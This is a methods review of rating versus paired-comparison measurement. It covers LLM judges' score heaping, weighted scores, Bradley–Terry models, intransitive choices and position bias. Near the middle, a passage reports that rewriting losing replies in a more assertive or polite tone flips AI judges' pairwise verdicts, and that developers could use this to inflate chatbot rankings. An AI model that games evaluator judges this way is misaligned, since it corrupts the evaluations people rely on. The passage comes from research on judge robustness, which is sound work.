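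Wood and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *A Comparison of Emotion Annotation Schemes*. Their raters agreed more when they rated the emotion in tweets on a scale than when they compared tweets. Licht and colleagues cite this as an exception to a literature that mostly favours comparisons, including work by Narimanzadeh and colleagues (2023).

However, agreement between raters may be the wrong thing to compare. If two tweets are equally cheerful, careful raters will split over which is more cheerful, although they might all have given both tweets a 5. Scores can still be accurate when raters disagree on individual pairs, because Thurstone's method relies on such splits.

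### Why models' scores heap

When Licht and colleagues asked language models to score texts from 1 to 9, the models used only a few of the numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave most of the ads either a 1 or an 8. Survey researchers call this heaping, and people do it too, for instance when they round their income. One likely cause in models is that round numbers are much more common than others in their training text. A large public collection of training text contains "25 percent" about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

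Heaping creates ties between texts that differ and makes distances between scores hard to interpret. Scores from different models also cluster on different numbers. For immigration fear, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from .08 to .78 across pairs of models.

A simple calculation recovers some of the lost detail. Before a model prints a score, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and plain scoring keeps only the most likely one. The weighted score averages over the whole scale instead:

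weighted score = [1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)] / [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(9)]

P(7) is the probability that the model answers 7, and so on. The division corrects for any probability that the model assigns to something other than a number from 1 to 9. Suppose a model scores two ads for negativity:

| | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Other answers | Plain score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
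| Ad A | 0 | .20 | .50 | .25 | .05 | 7 | 7.05 |
| Ad B | .10 | .30 | .45 | .10 | .05 | 7 | 6.58 |

Ad A's weighted score is (6 × .20 + 7 × .50 + 8 × .25) / .95 = 7.05. Both ads score 7 with plain scoring, but A scores half a point higher than B with weighted scoring.

The correction works less well when the model is very confident. If it gives 7 a probability of 98% and 8 the remaining 2%, the weighted score is 7.02, almost the same as the unweighted score of 7. Llama 3.3 70B behaves like this. Its weighted scores ranked the ads almost as well as those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, but stayed bunched near the ends of the scale. The typical error was .25 for Llama and .17 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

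### Comparisons against weighted scores

Licht and colleagues tested both formats on the ads, the immigration answers and 3,499 statements from hearings in the US House of Representatives. Online workers had compared the statements for grandstanding, or taking positions, praising or attacking instead of asking for facts. The models were given five worked examples, then either scored each text or compared the same pairs as the workers. The study judged the results against Bradley–Terry scores calculated from the workers' comparisons.

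Paired comparisons gave better measurements than plain scores. Weighted scores did better still, or at least as well:

| Rank correlation with human scores | Fear: pairs | Fear: weighted | Negativity: pairs | Negativity: weighted | Grandstanding: pairs | Grandstanding: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .75 | .78 | .74 | .90 | .36 | .61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .81 | .81 | .84 | .87 | .40 | .57 |
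| Qwen 2.5 32B | .85 | .85 | .85 | .90 | .59 | .61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .84 | .87 | .87 | .92 | .56 | .66 |

This result is surprising because the human standard came from paired comparisons, which should have favoured the models' paired comparisons. These did often reproduce the distances between texts better, an advantage that correlations don't measure. Their typical error for grandstanding was .19, against .29 for weighted scores from the largest Qwen model, although the weighted scores were slightly closer for the ads.

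Comparing helps people more than it helps models, largely because it removes differences between raters, as with Rita and Sam. A single model with a fixed prompt is one rater, so if it scores harshly, it does so for every text and the ranking does not change. The main fault left in its scores is heaping, which weighting largely fixes without any comparisons. Giving half the texts to one model and half to another would bring back the differences between raters.

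Weighted scores also need far fewer prompts than paired comparisons. Licht and colleagues showed each pair to the model in four arrangements to cancel the effects of order and labelling, so comparing all 6,489 immigration pairs takes 25,956 prompts. Scoring the 334 answers takes 334.

Weighting requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often restrict. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o gives probabilities for only the 20 most likely answers, and for over 90% of texts, at least one number from 1 to 9 was typically missing. Even so, GPT-4o's scores for the ads correlated .92 with the human scores, so the missing numbers probably had too little probability to matter.

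The human scores used as the standard also contain errors. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of immigration answers that the workers' scores and Qwen's weighted scores placed in opposite orders, choosing from the most extreme disagreements. Four people, including two of the study's authors, then compared the answers without knowing which method had produced which order. The majority agreed with Qwen's order in 41 cases and the workers' in one, and there was no majority verdict in the other 18. This suggests that a model's correlation with human scores can understate how well the model scores texts. It does not show that Qwen is more accurate in general, because extreme disagreements are the most likely to include a badly misplaced text.

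### Learning from pairs, scoring one text at a time

Researchers who already have human comparisons can use them to train a small model. Licht and colleagues did this with DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model about a hundredth the size of the largest ones they prompted. They trained it on the pairs the way AI developers train reward models, so it can score each new text without comparing it to another.

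| Rank correlation with human scores | Fear | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 500 pairs | .79 | .86 | .67 |
| Trained on 1,000 pairs | .83 | .88 | .70 |
| Trained on 2,000 pairs | .89 | .89 | .73 |
| Trained on all available pairs | .91 | .91 | .78 |
| Best prompted model | .87 | .92 | .66 |

Training on a thousand pairs was enough to beat prompting on grandstanding and to come close on the other two constructs. Grandstanding is the least familiar of the three and the one on which prompted models did worst, so it makes sense that examples helped most there. Training the same model to predict the Bradley–Terry scores directly took more data. Comparisons were therefore clearly better than scores for training, although they had no advantage in prompting.

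*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses AI judges instead of human ones. Five large models voted on pairs of news posts and pairs of potentially harmful requests to an AI assistant. Shi and colleagues used the resulting scale to train a nine-billion-parameter model, which gives weighted scores calculated from digit probabilities, much as in the formula above.

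For harmfulness, training the model on comparisons by AI judges worked almost as well as training it on human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions of individual people's ratings were off by .166 on average when it was trained on the AI comparisons and by .164 when it was trained on human ratings.

Using five judges instead of one made little difference. On 579 test records, a model trained on the panel's votes matched people's ratings of how stirring a news post was in 43.2% of cases, and one trained on a single judge's votes in 42.3%, a gap of about five records. The gap was a little wider on a larger set of 1,641 records, at 43.3% against 41.9%. This comparison tests the size of the panel, not whether pairs are better than ratings.

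### Checking both formats against exam results

All these studies use human judgments as the standard, and the way researchers collected those judgments may favour one format. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) avoided this by using an independent standard. They asked AI judges how hard medical exam questions were and compared the judgments with real candidates' results.

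The questions came from the US licensing exams for doctors (USMLE) and physician assistants (PANCE). Six open models rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100. They also picked the harder question in thousands of pairs, with every question appearing in at least 40. The models compared each pair in both orders, and if a model changed its answer, each question got half a win.

| Rank correlation with real difficulty, best judge | Ratings | Pairs, 5 per question | Pairs, 10 per question | Pairs, 40 per question |
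|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | .349 | .384 | .412 | .424 |
| PANCE | .411 | .402 | .428 | .439 |

With 40 comparisons per question, pairs did better than ratings in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam. For the best judge on the PANCE, however, five comparisons per question did slightly worse than one rating. Most of the improvement from adding comparisons came within the first 10 to 15. Extra comparisons did little to help the weakest model, whose correlation on the USMLE rose only from .158 with 5 comparisons per question to .174 with 40.

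Xiong and colleagues used plain ratings, and weighted ratings might have done as well as comparisons, so their results don't contradict those of Licht and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues suggest another reason for the advantage of comparisons. A rating of 60 means little unless the judge knows how able the candidates are, but the judge can say which of two questions is harder while knowing much less about the candidates. Raina and Gales, whose work they cite, found a larger gap with an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, whose comparisons of reading questions correlated .404 with difficulty and whose ratings correlated .183.

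Using a better model may matter more than using a better format. Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 5 rated each question in a separate test set once, without comparing questions. Its ratings correlated .443 with difficulty on the USMLE and .488 on the PANCE, nearly the same as the .447 and .494 that Xiong and colleagues reached with their best combinations of open-model comparisons, simulated answers and other features.

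Ranking and direct scoring performed almost equally well at judging biased language in news and social media. In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) had GPT-5-mini rank texts in groups of ten, which implies 45 pairs per group, and compared the results with its direct scores. For Reddit posts about social groups, the rankings correlated .537 with human labels and the direct scores .542. Among posts that people had labelled critical or discriminatory, the rankings did slightly better, at .536 against .505. The human labellers had put each post in one of four categories, so this time the standard may have favoured direct scoring.

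### Left and right in political arguments

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, come out more strongly in favour of pairs. They took arguments from *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, and had 22 language models place each one on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). Online workers then checked the models' work. They judged whether each of 1,000 arguments was political, and they compared 934 pairs drawn from 100 clearly political arguments, choosing the more left-wing argument in one task and the more right-wing in another.

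Krippendorff's alpha was .305 for the single judgments and .889 for the pairs. Robinson and colleagues take this as evidence that people struggle with absolute judgments and do better with comparisons. But the two tasks asked different questions, and nobody rated how far left or right an argument was. Raters could disagree in any format about whether "we need to look after people" is political, because they may define "political" differently.

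The two alphas also measure different kinds of agreement. The .305 is for agreement between individual workers, while the .889 is for agreement between two complete rankings, one from the "left-wing" task and one from the "right-wing" task, each pooling about 56 judgments per argument. Pooling that many judgments would make almost any format look reliable.

The individual answers tell another story:

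| | Single judgments | Pairs, "more left-wing" | Pairs, "more right-wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 2 | 3 (including "equal") | 3 (including "equal") |
| All three workers agreed | 48.5% | 27.9% | 22.5% |
| Expected if workers guessed evenly | 25% | 11% | 11% |

Agreement between two workers, after a rough correction for guessing, was about .3 for the single judgments and .15 to .2 for the pairs. About a third of the pairs were hard on purpose, joining arguments that the models had placed in the same tenth of the scale. Individual comparisons were no more consistent than individual classifications, and the reliable ranking came from combining many comparisons.

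Models can evidently recover much of a human ranking without comparing arguments directly. The models in this study scored each argument separately, yet the order implied by a single model's scores agreed with the human ranking at an alpha of .52 to .80. When Robinson and colleagues kept only pairs on which both people and models were confident, the best models reached about .86.

Comparing does not guarantee good judgments either. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models judge which of two arguments was more logical, more persuasive or more helpful in settling a disagreement. The models gave different answers across three runs in at most 7.75% of cases. But the best one agreed only moderately with people, with a kappa of .49 (another chance-corrected measure of agreement), and its scores correlated between .33 and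 .48 with those from human comparisons. Part of the shortfall may be human error, as only one person had judged each pair. Ocampo and colleagues did not test whether ratings would do better.

### Are pairs easier to sway?

Comparing two texts draws attention to their differences, including irrelevant ones. If two replies follow an instruction equally well but one sounds more confident, a judge who must choose may pick that one for its confidence. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes AI judges easier to mislead.

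They began with pairs of chatbot replies from MT-Bench and recorded which reply each of four open models preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, more complex or more polite and accommodating, with instructions to leave the facts alone, even the wrong ones. The judges assessed the pair again. Tripathi and colleagues counted how often the rewritten reply now won:

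| Share of verdicts that changed | Single scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| More complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More polite and accommodating | 9.7% | 34.9% |

Judgments of pairs flipped almost four times as often as separate scores, and the larger judges were no less susceptible than the small ones. Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges replies of equal quality and told them they could declare a tie. The judges did so at most 7.3% of the time when comparing pairs. When they scored the replies separately from 1 to 7, the scores matched in 85% to 93% of cases.

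Some of this stability could come from heaping, since a judge that gives nearly everything a 6 will rarely change its verdict when the text changes. Tripathi and colleagues' next experiment suggests that heaping is probably not the whole explanation. They compared replies that followed three computer-checkable formatting instructions with replies that broke one, two or all three. Both paired comparisons and single scores usually identified the better reply. Making the worse reply more assertive sharply reduced accuracy for pairs, especially when that reply had broken only one or two instructions, but left accuracy about the same for single scores. The single scores therefore reflected real faults and were largely unaffected by the change in tone.

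Tripathi and colleagues then showed that developers could exploit this. They made the replies of three low-ranked chatbots more assertive and recalculated the rankings. All three climbed considerably when the judge compared replies, but the rankings moved less when it scored them.

These are serious objections to using pairs to judge whether a reply is correct or follows instructions, but they apply less directly to social constructs. The judges were all open models from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to sway. More importantly, what counts as a distraction depends on the construct. A flattering tone should not affect a verdict on formatting, but it is part of what a judge should measure when asked which reply is more sycophantic.

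## Intransitive choices in people and in AI judges

A judge asked which of two replies is more sycophantic may decide by flattery in one pair and by agreement with a false claim in the next. The choices can then form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce such a cycle, so it matters how often cycles occur and what causes them.

### How three parts make a cycle

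Suppose manipulativeness has three parts, and three replies have the following levels of each, from 1 (a little) to 3 (a lot):

| | Pressure | Falsehood | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reply B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reply C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A rater compares replies on pressure, falsehood and flattery, and picks whichever reply is worse on most of them. Reply A is worse than B on pressure and falsehood, B is worse than C on pressure and flattery, and C is worse than A on falsehood and flattery. The rater therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A, without making a mistake or changing the rule.

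A rater who looked at each reply alone and added up its parts would give all three a 6, so the cycle would appear as a three-way tie. Single ratings can never form a cycle, because numbers have an order. The absence of cycles in rating data therefore doesn't show that the construct has only one dimension.

### Counting circular triads

A circular triad is a set of three items whose comparisons form a cycle. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out in 1940 how to count them from nothing more than each item's number of wins. If one rater compares every pair of n items once, and a stands for the wins of each item, the number of circular triads is

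d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½Σa²

Suppose a rater compares five replies, which win 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 of their comparisons. The first term is 5 × 4 × 9 / 12 = 15. The squared wins add up to 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 22, half of which is 11, so d = 15 − 11 = 4.

The formula works because every triad without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with three wins beats both others in three triads, one for each pair of items it beat, and an item with two wins does so in one triad. The five replies therefore account for 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 triads without a cycle, so the other four of the ten are circular.

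Five items can have at most five circular triads, which happens when each item wins two of its four comparisons. A rater who chose by coin toss would average 2.5, because five items form ten triads and two of the eight possible outcomes for each triad are circular. A rater with four circular triads therefore has more than random choices would produce on average.

The count of circular triads becomes less informative as more items are compared. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reports an argument by the psychologist H. William Morrison that the largest possible share of circular triads falls towards the 25% expected from coin flips as items are added. The maximum is 50% for five items and 29% for 21. Researchers looking for real cycles therefore do better to repeat a few well-chosen comparisons many times than to compare many items once.

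The number of circular triads is also a poor measure of how far a rater is from a consistent order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone whose choices between pairs of 102 objects all fit a single ranking, except for one reversed pair. If the objects in that pair are two places apart in the ranking, the reversal creates one circular triad. If they are the first and the last, it creates 100.

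### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Because repeated choices vary, researchers define transitivity by percentages. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. There are then three standards for the comparison of A with C:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of the other two percentages.
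- Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as the larger of the two.

If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the standards give these verdicts:

| A beats C | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | met | met | met |
| 75% | met | met | violated |
| 60% | met | violated | violated |
| 40% | violated | violated | violated |

Only the last row contains a cycle. At 75% and 60%, the order still holds but the Bradley–Terry distances no longer fit, as in the earlier example of the ten raters.

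### Tversky's gambles and applicants

Amos Tversky set out to produce violations of the weak standard. He started from a rule that an employer might reasonably follow. The employer hires the more intelligent applicant, but treats small differences in test scores as meaningless and decides those cases by experience. If applicants are lined up so that each is slightly more intelligent and less experienced than the one before, the employer prefers each applicant to the next. But the employer prefers the last applicant to the first, because the difference in their intelligence is too large to ignore.

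Tversky built five gambles on this pattern. The prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who tended to prefer the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing the two extremes. Over five weekly sessions, these eight compared every pair 20 times.

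Six of the students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and five of these violations were significant by Tversky's test. One student chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, yet chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time.

In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He kept the 15 students whose choices fitted the rule, estimated how large a gap in ability each of them ignored, and used that gap to create five new applicants. When two applicants were adjacent in ability, the students picked the less able one 78% of the time. They picked the least able applicant over the most able in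 only 2 of 45 choices. Of all the triads, 31% were intransitive, compared with the 20% expected if the students had met the weak standard and varied only by chance.

None of these students realised that their choices were circular, and a few asked to see the record. Tversky had selected people and options that were likely to give cycles, because he only wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced. As he acknowledged, the percentages therefore don't estimate how common cycles are.

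His explanation matters for the choice between ratings and comparisons. People can evaluate each option as a whole and then compare the totals, which always gives a transitive order. Or they can compare the options part by part and combine the differences. Tversky proved that with three or more parts, the second method is guaranteed to be transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. The rater who went by the majority of parts broke this condition by treating a gap of 1 and a gap of 2 alike. Tversky expected people to evaluate options as wholes when they see them one at a time, and part by part when the display puts matching parts side by side. If so, some of the cycles found with paired comparisons may be caused by the paired format itself.

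### Circular preferences or changing ones?

Regenwetter and his colleagues objected that a cycle in the percentages need not mean that anyone ever had circular preferences. Their argument also applies to the three manipulative replies. Suppose a rater attends to only one part at a time, and to each part equally often:

| What the rater attends to | Order, most manipulative first |
|---|---|
| Pressure | A, B, C |
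| Falsehood | C, A, B |
| Flattery | B, C, A |

At every moment the rater has a transitive order, but over many comparisons A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, occurring within a single person. Three raters who each cared about a different part would give the same percentages.

Changing orders can't explain every set of percentages. If A is above B in 90% of moments and B is above C in 90%, both must be true in at least 80%, and A is then above C. In general,

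P(A beats C) ≥ P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − 1

This condition is called the triangle inequality. The student in Tversky's experiment chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70% of the time, and the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60% of the time. If the choices came from a mixture of transitive orders, the student would have chosen $5.00 over $4.00 at least 30% of the time, but did so 15% of the time. With only 20 choices per pair, however, a shortfall this large could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of that student's choices together and got a p value of .34. Only one of the eight students violated the mixture model significantly.

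They then repeated the gamble experiment with 18 people they had not screened, adding two new sets of gambles. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices, both from the same person, violated the triangle inequality significantly. Four of 107 published datasets that pooled many people's choices also did. Both counts are about what chance would produce.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, replied that the test is too lenient. Suppose a person makes all three comparisons 100 times. In 66 rounds they pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they pick the exact reverse. Every round is a cycle, yet the data pass the test, because A beats B in 66% of rounds, B beats C in 66%, and A beats C in 34%, which is above the required 32%. Percentages for separate pairs can't distinguish this person from someone with changing but transitive preferences, so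 researchers have to look at the whole pattern of choices in each round.

Birnbaum also found that the choices in the new experiment violated the test's assumption that they were independent. For 15 of the 18 people, choices tended to be more similar in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. Even so, he agreed that the evidence for intransitive preferences was weak. He and Gutierrez had earlier asked 327 people to make each choice twice, to estimate their error rates, and only about 1% seemed truly intransitive on the three gambles analysed. He suspected that Tversky's few cycles might be real but arose because two nearly equal discs looked the same.

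More recent work has reopened the question with response times. People decide slowly when two options seem almost equally good, which is also when they make most errors. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, reasoned that cycles caused by error should contain at least one slow choice. They reanalysed two experiments on gambles:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
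|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that occurred, for the average person | 21% | 15% |
| Share of those made up entirely of fast choices | 54% | 90% |

This count is suggestive, but someone whose tastes change could choose quickly every time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' formal method combines response times with choice frequencies, and they argue that the cycles it identifies can't come from any mixture of transitive preferences and noise. They still found a substantial number of these cycles. Many followed Tversky's pattern, in which people accept a series of small trade-offs but reject the combined trade-off.

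*Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) still describes violations of transitivity as rare and debated. Nearly all of this evidence is about which gamble people want, which is a different task from judging which text is more manipulative. For rater studies, the safest conclusion is that a few cycles are normal and that most of them probably reflect slips, close calls or shifting attention. The Moscow students who compared their motives for attending class produced some cycles even when they compared people's ages, heights and weights.

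### Cycles in AI judges

Many public rankings of chatbots rely on an AI judge that compares each chatbot's replies with those of one fixed opponent, the baseline. This saves a lot of computing, but it works only if the judge is transitive. If it isn't, a chatbot may rank high because it happens to do well against that opponent.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption on AlpacaEval, a public collection of instructions for chatbots. Two OpenAI models judged which of two replies followed an instruction better, and did so for all three pairs among three chatbots. The simplest measure is the share of instructions on which the three verdicts were intransitive:

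| Chatbots compared | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All three far apart in quality | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One far ahead of two similar ones | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar ones far ahead of a third | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The stronger judge made more cycles when the chatbots were hard to tell apart, as people do. The weaker judge's rate of cycles was close to 25%, the rate expected from choosing at random, whatever it was comparing.

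This measure treats a near miss like a flat contradiction. If a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, it counts as intransitive whether it gives A a 49% chance against C or no chance at all. Xu and colleagues therefore added a softer measure. From the judge's probabilities for two of the pairs, they used the Bradley–Terry model to predict the third:

predicted log-odds of A over B = log-odds of A over C − log-odds of B over C

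They then measured how far the prediction was from the judge's actual probability, using a standard distance between distributions, and averaged over the three pairs. A judge that fits the model exactly scores 0. GPT-4-Turbo scored between .11 and .14, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about .26. This score tests the Bradley–Terry distances, so a judge can score above 0 without ever producing a cycle.

Averaged over all the instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 chatbots contained no cycles, because transitive cases outnumbered the few intransitive ones. The distances between chatbots were still inconsistent enough to affect rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each chatbot in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout.

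To remedy this, Xu and colleagues compare every chatbot with every other and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. With a correction for the length of replies, this raised the rank correlation with human votes from .950 to .964. The gain is small and the cycles remain, but no chatbot's position depends on a single opponent any more. They also propose a version that needs fewer comparisons. It picks opponents of similar strength, so a new chatbot needs about five opponents instead of nineteen or twenty. Adaptive pairing of this kind inflated the reliability coefficients of essay scores, but this version was tested on agreement with human votes and did almost as well as the full tournament.

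Changing the judge's instructions helped less. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles, but asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing it to declare a tie led to more. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing intransitive preferences from AI judges' training data.

Both judges that Xu and colleagues tested date from 2023, and the gap between their cycle rates suggests that stronger models make fewer cycles. These rates therefore shouldn't be applied to the models of 2026. But even a strong judge may make cycles on a construct with several parts, because the rater in the opening example did so without making an error.

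### Separating cycles from position bias

An AI judge may also favour whichever reply comes first, or whichever comes second. This position bias can produce a cycle by itself. For example, a judge that always picks the first reply will choose A when shown A then B, B when shown B then C, and C when shown C then A, which looks like a cycle. If the last pair is shown as A then C instead, the same judge picks A and its choices look perfectly consistent, even though the replies' content affected neither result.

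The usual correction is to show each pair in both orders and average the two results. A judge that always picks the first reply then averages 50% for every pair, which correctly reflects its lack of preference. Xu and colleagues found that this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44% compared with assigning the order at random. It did not help GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was so biased that over 96% of instructions had at least one verdict that depended on the order. Averaging left many of its preferences near 50%, where a tiny difference can change a verdict and create a cycle.

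Some cycles remained on instructions where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders for all three pairs, so something other than order caused them. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to criteria that shift between pairs, as in rock–paper–scissors. This is plausible, though they did not identify the criteria.

Newer judges are not immune to position bias. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, found that one open model, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, picked the first reply over 99% of the time. They also showed that averaging over both orders has a side effect, which a small example makes clear. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good replies 90% of the time, so the first position multiplies a reply's odds by 9. Reply A is better than B, and without the bias the judge would prefer it at odds of 2 to 1:

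| | Odds of A | Share picking A |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 2 | 67% |
| A shown first | 2 × 9 = 18 | 95% |
| A shown second | 2 / 9 = 0.22 | 18% |
| Average of both orders | 1.30 | 56% |

The average still favours A, but by 56% rather than 67%. On the log-odds scale, little more than a third of A's lead remains. An analyst would conclude that the judge can hardly tell the replies apart, although it would distinguish them quite well without the bias.

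Liu and colleagues avoid this by including position in the model:

log-odds of picking the first reply = sensitivity × (score of first − score of second) + position effect

Each judge has its own position effect and its own sensitivity, which is how strongly it responds to differences in quality. In the example, the position effect accounts for the factor of 9, and the model recovers the odds of 2 to 1. On MT-Bench, a model without a position term ranked Anthropic's early claude-v1 first. Adding the term put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes. The analyst needs a record of which reply was shown first, which is lost if the data list only winners and losers.

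### What a score means when the cycles are real

Some cycles may remain after position bias and chance are accounted for. The Bradley–Terry model will still produce scores. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, the model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the actual win rates are all 100% or 0%.

The scores then depend on which other items are in the set. Suppose a fourth reply, D, is just like B, so that B and D split their comparisons evenly. A now beats two of its three opponents, B and D each win one and a half comparisons on average, and C wins only one. The model ranks A as the most manipulative reply and C as the least, even though neither has changed and C still beats A whenever the two meet. When cycles are real, a score describes how an item does on average against the other items in the set, so adding or removing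 similar items can change the ranking.

A richer model can represent the cycle by adding a term for each match-up:

log-odds that A beats B = score(A) − score(B) + match-up(A, B)

The match-up term has the opposite sign when A and B trade places. If every pair had its own free term, the model would fit any data and predict nothing, so it needs a restriction. One option is to give each item two coordinates, x and y, and set

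match-up(A, B) = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

Three items spaced evenly around a circle then each beat the next by the same margin. The ordinary scores capture as much of the result as a ranking can, and the match-up terms capture the rest. Each item now has three numbers to estimate instead of one, which takes more comparisons.

Another option is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and its own share of the comparisons. This matches Regenwetter's explanation, in which attention moves between pressure, falsehood and flattery. Fang and colleagues warn that such mixtures are notoriously difficult to analyse. Birnbaum's example applies here too, because percentages for separate pairs may fit both kinds of model equally well. To choose between them, a researcher needs to know which choices the same rater made in the same session.

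If a researcher already suspects what the parts are, asking raters about each one separately is simpler. Raters would then order the replies A, B, C for pressure; C, A, B for falsehood; and B, C, A for flattery. None of these scales would contain a cycle. To produce an overall ranking, the researcher would still have to decide how much each part counts. If falsehood counts double, for example, C ranks as the most manipulative with 9 points, followed by A with 8 and B with 7.

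## Raters who disagree about which item has more

When 60% of a large panel pick reply A over reply B as the more manipulative, the Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by 0.41, the log-odds of 60%. The raters may all find the replies almost equal and lean slightly towards A. The same gap could also arise if six raters in ten are sure of A and the other four are just as sure of B, in which case no rater sees the small difference that the model estimates.

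Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of single, anonymous choices can tell these panels apart. They also consider raters who see no difference but have to pick a reply anyway. A made-up example shows what each panel would produce:

| | Everyone leans slightly towards A | 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 20% always pick A, 80% see no difference and guess |
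|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments for A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry gap | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two raters disagree with each other | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| One rater, asked twice, gives two answers | 48% | 0% | 40% |

Only asking the same rater again reveals a difference. Call a rater's leaning the share of times they pick A minus the share of times they pick B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. Saravanan and colleagues show that

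disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = ½ × variance of the leanings

On the divided panel, the leanings are all 1 or −1 and average 0.2, so their variance is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. Half of that is 0.48, which matches the table. A "no difference" button would show which raters are guessing.

The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, so an unsure rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look convinced. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated raters, which have no memory. Raters may also disagree consistently because some of them misread the instructions the same way both times, rather than because their values differ.

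Asking each rater about many different pairs avoids the memory problem. The 40% who pick B are not guessing if they also tend to pick the more flattering reply in other pairs while the rest of the panel picks the pushier one.

### Why a hundred tastings were not enough

Collecting more judgments averages out noise but does not remove disagreement between raters. Suppose ten raters each compare A with B ten times. If each picks A 60% of the time at random, the share of picks for A has a standard error of √(0.24/100), or about 5 percentage points. If six always pick A and four always pick B, the hundred judgments reflect only ten opinions, and the standard error for the wider population is √(0.24/10), or about 15 points. Further repeats by the same ten people would not reduce it. Adding a thousand new raters would reduce it, but four in ten of them would still pick B.

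People have lasting disagreements about which foods they prefer. Luckett, Burns and Jenkinson (2020), in *Estimates of relative acceptability from paired preference tests*, calculated scores for products from people's choices between pairs, because people use the usual nine-point liking scale inconsistently. When Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed these choices, the scale separation reliability for cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza was below .8, even though each product had appeared in over 100 comparisons and about 20 are generally enough.

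A reliability that low after so many comparisons means the scores were close together. With 100 fairly even comparisons, a score has a standard error of about 0.2, so a reliability below .8 implies that the scores had a standard deviation below 0.45, compared with a typical 2.5 for essays. A product one standard deviation above another would win at most 61% of comparisons between the two.

Kinnear and colleagues suggest that tastes differed. This is likely, but the products may also have been hard to tell apart, and the pooled choices cannot show which explanation is right. Each person compared only three pairs of coffees, or five pairs of ice creams or pizzas, which is too few to learn much about any individual. A fourth dataset, on cola, had ten comparisons per person and a higher reliability. But the reliability formula does not account for who made each choice, so the extra comparisons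 per person could have raised reliability only by increasing the total number of comparisons or by making people more careful. People may also agree more about cola.

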